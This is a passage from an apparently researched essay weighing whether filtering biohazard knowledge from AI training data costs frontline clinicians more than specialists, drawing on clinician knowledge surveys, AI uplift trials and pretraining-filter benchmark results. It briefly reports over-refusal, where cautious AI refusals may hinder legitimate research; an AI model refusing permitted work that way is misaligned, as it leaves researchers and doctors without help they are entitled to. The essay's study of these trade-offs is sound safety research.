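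Her complaint, however, is not about filtering. All the tasks in the study are laboratory or computational research, and no clinicians were tested, so the results cannot show whether researchers lose more than clinicians. The safety benefit is also uncertain. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compared 19 models on matched research prompts, treats it as an open question whether cautious refusals prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder legitimate research.

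Wintermute and colleagues support one part of the specialists' case, arguing that a consumer assistant open to everyone and a controlled platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

### What the general model has to keep

The general model is good enough for an emergency doctor only if it keeps response knowledge. O'Brien describes the model's limit as a level of difficulty, the first year of a PhD, but filters remove pages by subject. A filter that targets plague removes basic pages along with advanced ones, so a model could explain graduate-level cell biology and still be vague on the basic facts about plague that the doctor needs.

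A model can score well on biology and still lack clinical knowledge. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and kept biology, their largest models did little or no worse on biology questions but scored around chance on exam questions for doctors. A hazard filter has a much narrower target, and its effect on clinical knowledge has to be measured directly. Whether the public loses little depends on that effect, not on how many people need advanced virology.

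The loss would be less dangerous if the general model declined questions outside its knowledge and sent the doctor elsewhere. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave coherent but false answers to health questions, such as naming cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. The researchers then trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method may therefore affect whether the doctor gets a warning or a wrong answer stated confidently.

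The two-model plan also changes who loses. If everyone has to use a single filtered model, the specialist may well lose most, especially when leverage is taken into account. If she can register for the fuller model, she avoids most of that loss, and the people who still lack the hazard knowledge are those who did not register or did not qualify. A small-town doctor with no reason to expect plague, for example, is unlikely to have applied for access to a model for biologists.

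O'Brien's proposal could work differently. The developer already has the removed documents and could sort them again, returning treatment guidelines, poison-centre advice and reporting rules to the general model and reserving the rest for registered users. Some documents, like the review article on the plague bacterium, would still be hard to place. The public's loss would then depend on how well the developer sorted the documents.

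## What frontline defenders know without AI

Researchers have tested doctors on plague and similar diseases, although the most informative test is more than twenty years old. Between July 2003 and June 2004, Sara Cosgrove and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave multiple-choice questions about anthrax, botulism, plague and smallpox to 631 doctors at 30 US training programmes in internal medicine. Nearly all were residents, who have qualified but are still training in their field. Only 30 were attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents. After the first test, the doctors took an online course on the four diseases and then answered a second set of questions. CIDRAP News' *Physicians falter on test of bioterrorism awareness* (2005) gives the scores:

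| | Correct diagnosis | Correct management |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 70.5% | 17.0% |
| Smallpox | 50.7% | 14.6% |
| Botulism | 49.6% | 60.2% |
| Plague | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| Average before the course | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Average after the course | 79.0% | 79.1% |

The first-test scores support the premise that frontline defenders lack hazard knowledge. The doctors scored lowest on plague, the disease in the opening case, diagnosing it correctly about one time in six and choosing the right management one time in ten. If the questions had the usual four or five options, random guessing would have produced higher scores, so the doctors were probably picking more familiar illnesses that the cases resembled. An emergency doctor works in a different department but has probably had no more practice with plague.

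The doctors in training were better at recognizing anthrax than the other diseases. In HealthDay's *Doctors in Training Don't Recognize Botulism or Smallpox* (2005), Stephen Sisson, one of the researchers, credits the publicity around the 2001 anthrax attacks, from which doctors learned to look for a telltale widening in the chest. They evidently did not learn how to manage the disease, since they chose the right management only 17% of the time.

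First-, second- and third-year residents all scored about the same, presumably because they see hundreds of pneumonia cases over three years but no cases of plague. Attending physicians did better but still averaged only 50.0%, compared with 36.9% for residents. The study included only 30 attendings, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

The doctors knew the course was about bioterrorism, although the researchers had told them that some of the illnesses might have other causes. This may help explain why 42.6% of them mistook a rash typical of chickenpox for smallpox. A doctor on an ordinary shift gets no such hint, so she would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more real cases. The doctors who took part may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since only about a quarter of the 2,407 invited accepted.

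Management scores rose by more than 50 percentage points after the course, which suggests that the doctors had lacked exposure to the material rather than the ability to learn it. There was no later test to show how much they remembered after a year. In ASIS International's *Diagnosing a Problem* (2006), Sisson says that continuing education works best every year or every other year, so he seems to have expected the gains to fade.

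### Recognising a hazard and reporting it

The two columns of scores measure different problems, since a doctor can look up a forgotten treatment but not a disease she hasn't thought of. Most of the doctors' trouble with anthrax was with treatment, which they could have looked up, but they usually failed to diagnose plague at all.

Some experts thought at the time that Cosgrove and colleagues expected too much of physicians. Luciana Borio, then at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity, told HealthDay that there was "no reason on earth" for physicians to know how to manage plague. In her view, they need to notice that something is abnormal and tell public health officials, who can identify the disease and advise on treatment. David Katz of Yale disagreed, arguing that doctors must be able to handle threats they may never see competently.

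By Borio's standard, a doctor who fails the test could still do the most important thing, but evidence from Saudi Arabia suggests that many would not. In *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism*, Nofal, AlFayyad and colleagues (2021) tested 1,030 doctors, nurses, paramedics and poison-centre and laboratory staff at three large hospitals in Riyadh. One question was when a doctor who suspects anthrax or smallpox must notify the Ministry of Health. 26.2% chose the right answer, which was to phone as soon as there is a provisional diagnosis. Another 38.5% would have waited for laboratory confirmation.

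The Riyadh staff were much better at recognising an outbreak in the abstract. More than 80% knew that a sudden influx of patients with flu-like symptoms may be the earliest sign of an attack. But a single patient with plague would not give them that sign, and a hospital that waits for laboratory results would not respond until after the first night.

The staff averaged 4.92 correct answers on 12 multiple-choice questions about the diseases and how to respond to them, compared with about three expected from guessing. Nofal and colleagues took those questions from an earlier study, whose participants averaged 8.4. Given such a large difference on the same questions, one hospital system's score may not be typical of frontline staff everywhere.

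The staff seem to have done better on a second test, averaging 60% on 38 true-or-false statements, but this score probably overstates what they knew. They were right more than 80% of the time on 17 of the 18 true statements, but less than 65% of the time on each of the 20 false ones. Someone who agreed with every statement would have scored 47%, so part of their score probably comes from a habit of agreeing with whatever sounds sensible.

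### Why job titles are a poor guide

In Riyadh, staff in the adult and paediatric emergency departments scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than paramedics did. They also outscored staff of the poison centres and laboratories, who might be expected to know more about dangerous agents.

This result is limited evidence because only 40 people worked in the poison centres and laboratories, and Nofal and colleagues grouped the two together. The questions were also mostly about infections, and several covered the symptoms of smallpox and anthrax, which people who handle overdoses or process blood samples have little occasion to learn. Still, sorting these hospital workers into experts and non-experts by department would have put them in the wrong order.

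Previous training was a better guide to scores than age or experience. People trained in bioterrorism preparedness scored higher on both tests, but 79.4% of participants had received no such training. On the true-or-false test, older staff did better than the youngest, but staff with more than ten years' experience did worse than those with less, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

The wider literature covers some kinds of frontline defender much better than others. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices associated with bioterrorism preparedness in healthcare workers* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies published between 2008 and early 2023, nine of them from the United States. Seven studied only nurses or nursing students, two studied dental professionals, and just one, in Nebraska, was devoted to ambulance staff. The review listed the topics the studies covered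 but did not combine their scores, so it gives no average for frontline staff. It also judged that nine of the 16 studies failed at least one quality criterion.

These studies provide the least evidence about small response teams. The 131 paramedics in Riyadh worked with large hospitals, and neither Cosgrove and colleagues nor Nofal and colleagues tested firefighters. A volunteer fire crew plausibly knows little about nerve agents, but this is mainly an inference from the crew's limited time and money for training.

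### Chemical and radiological hazards

Chemical emergencies leave less time to look things up, and test scores on them are even lower. In spring 2023, hospital staff, paramedics and senior medical students in western Sweden took three short tests, reported in *Chemical, biological and nerve gas attacks* (Castellheim, Persson and colleagues, 2025). Each question had five options, so guessing would have given a score of 20%.

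| Share of correct answers | Biological agents | Chemical agents | Nerve gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | 46% | 45% | 25% |
| Protecting oneself and others | 45% | 25% | 21% |
| Treating patients | 31% | 11% | 18% |

The two treatment scores below 20% may partly reflect missing knowledge rather than false beliefs, because the researchers allowed "do not know" as an answer, and it counts the same as a mistake. The 11% score comes from only two questions. Only 139 people took part in the three tests, about 16% of those the researchers think they reached. Castellheim and colleagues suspect that people who already knew something about the subject were more likely to reply, in which case the typical score would be even lower.

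The nerve-gas result is the most worrying because the doctors tested were the kind who would be keeping a poisoned patient breathing. All 35 were anaesthesiologists, who in Sweden run intensive care and also go out with ambulance crews, and 21 of them were senior consultants. They answered 27.1% of the treatment questions correctly, compared with 20.4% for the students. Their skill with ventilators and sedatives would still greatly help the patient, but they would need to get the facts about the poison from someone or something else.

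The evidence on radiation is patchier but points the same way. *Differences in the Awareness and Knowledge of Radiological and Nuclear Events* reports a survey of doctors, nurses and logistics staff in Japan. Around 80% or more of each group answered correctly about the country's disaster team. About half knew what decontamination an injured or burned patient needs after a nuclear detonation, and accuracy was very low on most other questions. Doctors did not do significantly better than the other groups on questions about protective equipment or radioactive material inside the body.

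*Awareness and preparedness level of medical workers for radiation and nuclear emergency*, a review, describes a survey of 59 emergency department staff in one city who scored higher, averaging 66% for knowledge and clinical skills. Nurses scored well below doctors in several areas. The questions differ from study to study, so the gap between 66% and much lower scores elsewhere may reflect differences in the questionnaires as much as differences in the people surveyed.

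### What medical students learn

Most medical schools in the UK and the Republic of Ireland had no specific teaching on this material in 2012. For *Undergraduate teaching on biological weapons and bioterrorism at medical schools* (2013), Green, Cladi and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 38 schools in the second half of that year, and 34 completed it. Six included specific teaching on bioterrorism, four on chemical weapons and three on radiation used as a weapon. Four schools planned to introduce teaching on bioterrorism.

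The schools gave practical reasons. Several had no room in the curriculum, and some pointed out that the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, did not require the subject. One school called a doctor's chances of ever dealing with a case "vanishingly small". Another said that no junior doctor would be expected to handle a suspected case alone. Green and colleagues answer that patients are likely to go first to an emergency department or a family practice, where the doctor who sees them may be quite junior. A senior colleague can help only once that doctor realises the case is unusual.

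The survey measured teaching rather than knowledge. Students may learn about plague or anthrax in a microbiology course that never mentions bioterrorism, which would help them recognise a natural case just as well. At one school, about half the year group took an optional placement on an infectious diseases unit, where they could learn to recognise such infections.

More recent figures from Sweden are no better. Castellheim and colleagues cite a study in which medical students received a median of two hours of teaching on all of disaster medicine, and nursing students four. On the Swedish tests of biological agents and nerve gas, students scored below doctors in every section. On chemical agents, however, students were better than doctors and paramedics at identifying the agent (49.2% against 40.0%).

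### Confidence is not knowledge

Many surveys ask health workers how prepared they feel instead of testing them. Nofal and colleagues cite a survey, conducted before the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which 24% of US family physicians thought they could recognise a bioterrorism event. That figure measures the doctors' confidence, and some of the other 76% might have been able to recognise one.

Self-ratings and tests can rank professions differently. *An assessment of bioterrorism competencies among health practitioners in Australia* (Canyon, 2010) collected 77 valid responses from health workers who rated their own competence from 1 to 5. Clinicians generally rated themselves below public health leaders, communicable disease specialists and environmental health staff, and doctors rated themselves below nurses. On the Riyadh true-or-false test, doctors scored above nurses. The countries and questions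 differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that it is risky to infer the Australian doctors' knowledge from their low self-ratings. Canyon considers whether the doctors were more honest or the others overconfident, but thinks it more likely that the doctors had heavier workloads and wanted more training.

The Australian results are also weak evidence about typical clinicians because Canyon recruited mainly from the students and graduates of one university's public health centre. Most respondents therefore already had more relevant training than an average doctor.

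Confidence matters in its own right, because people who know they lack the necessary skills are more likely to call for help. The Swedish anaesthesiologists seem to have recognised their limits. About 85% of their ratings of existing competence on nerve gas were in the low half of the scale, in line with their test scores. It is more dangerous when a doctor feels wrongly sure that a patient has ordinary pneumonia. A survey about bioterrorism will rarely detect this misplaced confidence, because she would not think the question applied to her.

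### Applying old scores to doctors today

Later residents may know more about plague than those whom Cosgrove and colleagues tested in 2003 and 2004. In 2001 an expert panel of the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended teaching students about bioterrorism, and Green and colleagues note that a number of US schools then did so. Most of the residents tested had probably finished much of medical school before this teaching could have had much effect.

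Today's residents may know less about anthrax than the score of 70.5% suggests, because that score came two or three years after attacks that had been front-page news, and most of them were children then. The COVID-19 pandemic may have raised awareness of infectious hazards generally, which is how Castellheim and colleagues explain the better Swedish scores on biological agents. It is unclear whether that awareness helps a doctor tell plague from influenza.

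Doctors also have better access to information than they did in 2004. These tests all used questionnaires, but a doctor on duty can search online and usually call a colleague. The 16.3% score on plague is therefore about right as a baseline for measuring uplift unless the doctor would have suspected something and looked it up, in which case it is too low.

### How much more do specialists know?

These studies barely test the premise that specialists already hold the knowledge, though it sounds almost true by definition. Cosgrove and colleagues compared residents with senior doctors at the same internal medicine programmes, not with specialists in plague or smallpox. Nofal and colleagues listed infectious-disease physicians as a separate profession in their questionnaire, but published the results for all physicians together. Canyon's sample included six communicable disease specialists, who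 rated themselves 4.33 out of 5 on average at recognising unusual events, against 3.56 for clinicians. With only six specialists, the difference could be chance, and the ratings measure confidence rather than knowledge.

Specialists presumably know their own hazard well, but few are specialists in every subject that a broad hazard filter covers. Outside their own field, they may need the same help an emergency doctor does.

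The review of radiation preparedness cites research suggesting that even staff at medical centres in the Radiation Injury Treatment Network may lack the expertise to manage a radiation incident promptly. A generalist would expect to refer patients to these centres.

In the earlier worked example, a generalist without AI acted correctly in 45% of cases and a specialist in 90%. The 45% happens to be close to the average diagnosis score of 46.8%, but it is too high if acting correctly includes managing the patient, and far too high for plague. No comparable test supports the 90%. If specialists were at 75% instead, a model could add up to 25 points rather than 10, and they would have more to lose from a filter.

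## Whether AI helps novices more than specialists

To find out who gains more from AI, researchers need four scores on the same tasks: novices with and without AI, and specialists with and without AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, obtained three of the four. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about solving practical problems in virology, the average scores were:

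| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Experts | 22.2% | Not tested |

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised the novices' score by 22.6 percentage points, enough to overtake experts working without it. The study gave AI only to the novices, so it does not show whether novices or experts gain more from it. Experts had plenty of room for a larger gain, which would have required them to score above 44.8% with AI.

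### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus a choice of leading models from 2025. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

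Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI as without it. Novices with AI outscored unaided experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues, so their scores may understate what they can do at work.

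AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks. The novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it, but all of them had received the scientific paper that described the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant the novices only had to read the method, not search for it, although they also report that the models refused some requests and that the instructions contained a mistake. If they are right, an emergency doctor who already has the plague guideline open will gain much less from a model than one who does not know which guideline to open.

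The virology scores come from the ten people without a scientific background, who differ from specialists far more than an emergency doctor does. An emergency doctor would start from a higher score and so have less to gain, but she might also use the model better. The ten left a lot of the help unused. In molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who had several models to choose from. The novices were also overconfident, averaging only about 45% with AI and about 35% without it on answers they said they were completely sure of.

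The benefit was much smaller in practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' experience of this kind of work. They had to complete five tasks from virology research with no instruction beyond safety training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

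Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their later analysis, which combined the results of all the tasks, suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI having no effect, but an effect much above two and a half times is unlikely. People with AI did tend to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

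Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some skills are easier to learn from a video than from text, and defenders need a few of these, such as safely taking off contaminated protective clothing. But the doctor's first steps in the plague case require no manual skill, so the written tests are probably the better guide to those steps.

Refusal safeguards can't explain the small effect in the laboratory, because Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Both studies therefore come close to measuring what people can do with a model that has the knowledge and shares it.

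Hong and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of AI depended on biology experience. They could test this on only one task, growing cells, and found no evidence that it did. Nearly everyone in the trial was a beginner, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

### How a good answer gets lost

Medical advice is closer to a frontline defender's work than laboratory research is, and AI gave no benefit in a large trial with members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

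Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the comparison group. Using AI made no significant difference to which action people chose.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 points less than when they had the full description, largely because users had not passed on everything they knew. Users then left the relevant condition out of their final answers about half the time, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

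Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Users were also poor at picking out good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at about 39%. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

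All three models were old when the trial appeared, and newer ones may elicit more of the facts that users leave out. Still, people without medical training often do not know which symptoms matter or which of three suggestions to take seriously.

An emergency doctor is much better placed, because she describes patients to colleagues every day and would recognise many wrong suggestions. But she may leave out a fact that seems irrelevant until she has thought of the disease. If she types in the fever and the bloody cough but not the patient's job trapping rodents, the model is unlikely to put plague near the top of its list.

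A trial with medical students suggests how much difference a full description makes. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three written cases with conventional resources, either alone or alongside GPT-4o, which was also one of the models in the trial with the public. This time the researchers supplied a standard prompt, told the students to enter the whole case and made them try again if they left something out. Students with GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others, nearly all of whom had used Google. On the case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with GPT-4o were right, compared with none of the others.

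The students also knew far more medicine than the average member of the public, so the better prompt may not be the only reason they did better. Bad advice still misled some of them. On a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the model usually put a related childhood disease first, and the share of students in the AI group with the right answer fell from 73.5% before consulting it to 52.9% afterwards. Two students avoided the mistake by asking the model about the age limit for the childhood disease, a question that takes some medical knowledge to think of.

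Using the model also removed the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Among students without AI, those who felt surer were more often right. Losing this correlation is a serious drawback for a frontline defender who has to decide whether to call for help.

### Doctors with different amounts of experience

Trials with doctors at several levels of expertise test the argument more directly, because they give AI to specialists too. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese study of rare blood diseases, is the closest match to the plague case. It recruited 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels: doctors just past residency, attending physicians from other fields, attending haematologists (specialists in blood diseases) and consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases from the admission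 notes, then saw a model's list of the ten most likely diagnoses and answered again.

At first, both groups of haematologists clearly outscored both groups of non-haematologists. After everyone had seen the list, the non-haematologists had improved significantly, the haematologists had not, and no significant difference between the four groups remained. We would expect this pattern if the argument for frontline defenders is right, although with seven doctors in a group the study could have missed a modest gain among the specialists. The doctors also did not have to query the model themselves, so they avoided the problems that kept the public from succeeding in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

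The benefit depended on the model being right. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not prevent this. Yu and colleagues also found that the models did worst on four diseases that mostly had fewer publications than the others. The amount of text is not the whole explanation, because those diseases are hard to diagnose anyway and the models did well on one disease with few publications. But a hazard filter does reduce the amount of text about a disease that a model is trained on.

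Three other studies give scores that can be used to compare gains. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested a purpose-built system on treatment decisions for stroke. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2026) had radiologists diagnose brain tumours from scans, with up to three suggestions per case. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) covers 42 orthopaedic doctors and 40 rare diseases. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

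| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Net cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke: non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% | 25 | 62% |
| Stroke: junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% | 17 | 50% |
| Brain tumours: trainees | 62.5% | 81.1% | 19 | 50% |
| Brain tumours: board-certified radiologists | 80.7% | 90.2% | 10 | 49% |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases: mid-level doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 27 | 46% |
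| Rare orthopaedic diseases: senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 25 | 60% |

In percentage points, the less experienced doctors gained more in every pair, though only slightly more in orthopaedics. But with AI, trainee and board-certified radiologists both cut their errors by about half, and senior orthopaedic doctors cut theirs by a larger share than their juniors did. So the experienced doctors gained fewer points because they had fewer errors to correct, not because AI worked less well for them.

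Percentage points are the right measure for patients, because they show how many more people get a correct diagnosis. The percentage cut in errors is more useful for predicting results on other tasks. If AI removes about half of anyone's errors, specialists will gain little on cases they nearly always get right and a lot on cases they usually get wrong.

These numbers are rough. Song and colleagues had only five readers, and the model was given a structured report by an expert radiologist that the readers did not see, so part of their gain may have come from that expert. In the orthopaedic study, the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant (P = 0.10), but the paper cautions that this does not prove both groups benefit equally. The most senior specialists in the stroke study also improved, but not significantly, which the paper attributes to their high starting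 scores.

The studies also differed in who the less experienced doctors were. In the orthopaedic study, both groups worked in the specialty and differed in rank, so even the mid-level group is a poor stand-in for an emergency doctor facing plague. The haematology and stroke studies included doctors from outside the specialty, which is the position the emergency doctor would be in, and there it was clearer that AI helped the outsiders more than the specialists.

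A trial in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease, fits this pattern less well. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of answers with AI and 37.2% without it. The researchers found no significant difference in how much AI helped specialists and others, or more and less experienced doctors, but they stress that the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

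### What the comparison group could use

Some of these studies probably overstate uplift because they kept doctors from using their normal resources. The orthopaedic doctors could not consult textbooks, guidelines or websites between their two attempts. The comparison group in the nephrology trial had no competing resources either, which Bentegeac and colleagues list among the likely reasons for their positive result.

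In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors, about half of them residents, to use conventional resources with or without a language model. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the model added only 2 percentage points, with an interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. The trial took place in late 2023, and 28% of the doctors had used a language model once or never. But the medical students in the trial by Roemer and colleagues gained 45 points over classmates who had the internet, so ordinary search does not always make up for the lack of a model.

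Training may explain some of the variation. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course in using AI and then scored 71.4% with a model, against 42.6% without one. Four hours of training did not help the laboratory novices much, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A course probably helps most when people already know enough about the subject to apply what they learn.

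### What the reviews find

Reviews that combine many studies give the argument for frontline defenders only moderate support. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, looked for experiments with at least 30 health professionals and found 45. Where these compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts, the results were:

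| Who improved more with AI | Studies |
|---|---|
| Both about equally | 9 |
| Non-experts | 6 |
| Experts | 2 |

"About equally" includes cases in which neither group improved much, such as the trial by Goh and colleagues. Non-experts benefited more in three times as many studies as experts did, but the most common finding was no difference between the groups. This count gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

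Two of the studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice from AI. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts also tended to trust AI less or find it less helpful. Distrust protects specialists from the model's mistakes, but it can also make them miss its correct answers. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases that doctors had first got wrong, and the doctors adopted its answer in fewer than half of them.

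Research on medical images more strongly suggests that AI helps non-experts most. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally gained the most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, though many of those studies had only one reader at a given experience level. A meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, cited in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that clinicians at every level can benefit and that those with limited experience benefit most.

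*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection, reports a gain of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study covered seniors and the studies defined "junior" in different ways.

Another reason not to rely on this research is that most of these tools recognise patterns in images, and their users do not have to describe a case or ask a question. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used language models. Removing text about plague from pretraining data would not affect a program trained on X-rays of broken wrists. The imaging studies can show that help often benefits less experienced people most, but their users did not face the difficulties that members of the public had with chatbots.

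### How much specialists could gain

Specialists barely need AI for problems they already solve nearly every time, but it can help them with harder ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts without AI got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even within their own areas of specialisation. In the nephrology trial, most of the doctors who gained about 20 points on difficult kidney cases were kidney specialists. Specialists who can learn about their own subfield from a model therefore have something to lose when a filter removes that subject.

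Specialists working outside their own fields seem to benefit from AI much as generalists do. In the study by Yu and colleagues, attending physicians from other specialties started well behind the haematologists despite their experience, but caught up once they had seen the model's list. A virologist advising on a nerve agent, or a toxicologist faced with an unusual infection, would be in a similar position.

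Hong and colleagues argue that experts can also ask a precise question, fit the answer into work they already understand and notice when it is wrong, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next. They suggest this advantage as one reason why their novices gained so little while other studies have shown AI systems speeding up the work of trained researchers. This is an interpretation, because their trial included no experts. General practice trainees interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described using the same advantage when they form their own view of a case before asking a model what they have missed. One reported being "inspired" by the suggestions but not persuaded. Working this way requires enough knowledge to form a view first, which the emergency doctor has for pneumonia but not for plague.

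Some of specialists' gains don't show up as correct answers. The fracture review reports that experts benefited mainly by catching subtle injuries, disagreeing with one another less and, in some studies, reading scans faster. But AI doesn't always save time. The medical students took an average of 505 seconds with AI and 287 without it, and the nephrology trial found no difference in time. The savings may be larger in research, where Kyle O'Brien reports that models automate his experiments, but a test of diagnosis would not measure them.

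Developers' thresholds for dangerous ability do not measure how much specialists gain from a model. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is based on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, but a model that falls well short of that can still save such a specialist weeks of work.

The trials make the earlier worked example look too generous to the argument for frontline defenders. In that example an unfiltered model added 35 points for a generalist and 3 for a specialist. Among the doctors in these studies, those with less experience or from outside the field typically gained 19 to 27 points, and the more experienced ones about 10 to 25. Suppose the gains are 25 points for the generalist and 15 for the specialist, with the same caseloads and headcounts as before and a filter that again removes the whole gain:

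| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per case | 25 points | 15 points |
| Loss per person per year | 0.25 cases | 3 cases |
| Total loss per year | 25 cases | 3 cases |

The generalist still loses more per case than the specialist, but less than twice as much, compared with almost 12 times as much in the first example. Each specialist now loses 12 times as much in a year as each generalist. The generalists together still lose more, but the totals would be equal if the specialist's cases were worth about eight times as much as the generalist's, instead of 58 times. A specialist who writes treatment protocols or develops vaccines could meet that condition much more easily.

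## Whether filtering removes the knowledge that frontline defenders use

Most of the worked examples so far assume that a filter removes all the help an AI model would have given. A real filter might remove most of what a virologist uses and leave most of what an emergency doctor uses. Let g be the share of a generalist's gain from AI that a filter removes, and s the share of a specialist's. With the gains in the last example, 25 points for the generalist and 15 for the specialist, the losses per case are:

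generalist's loss = 25 × g

specialist's loss = 15 × s

The generalist loses more per case than the specialist only if g is more than 0.6 times s. If a filter removes all of the specialist's help (s = 1) and half of the generalist's (g = 0.5), for example, the specialist loses 15 points and the generalist 12.5. But with the same caseloads and headcounts as before, generalists as a group lose more than specialists once g exceeds 0.12 times s.

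Nobody appears to have measured either share. The published experiments test hazard knowledge and general knowledge, and the doctor's questions about plague fall between the two.

### What a thorough filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained only until the models could reach 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, which is only four percentage points above the 46% someone would score by always picking the longest of the four options.

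The researchers therefore prepared two stricter versions. One drops the questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the options. For this version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

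| | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter (classifier review in the final stage) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

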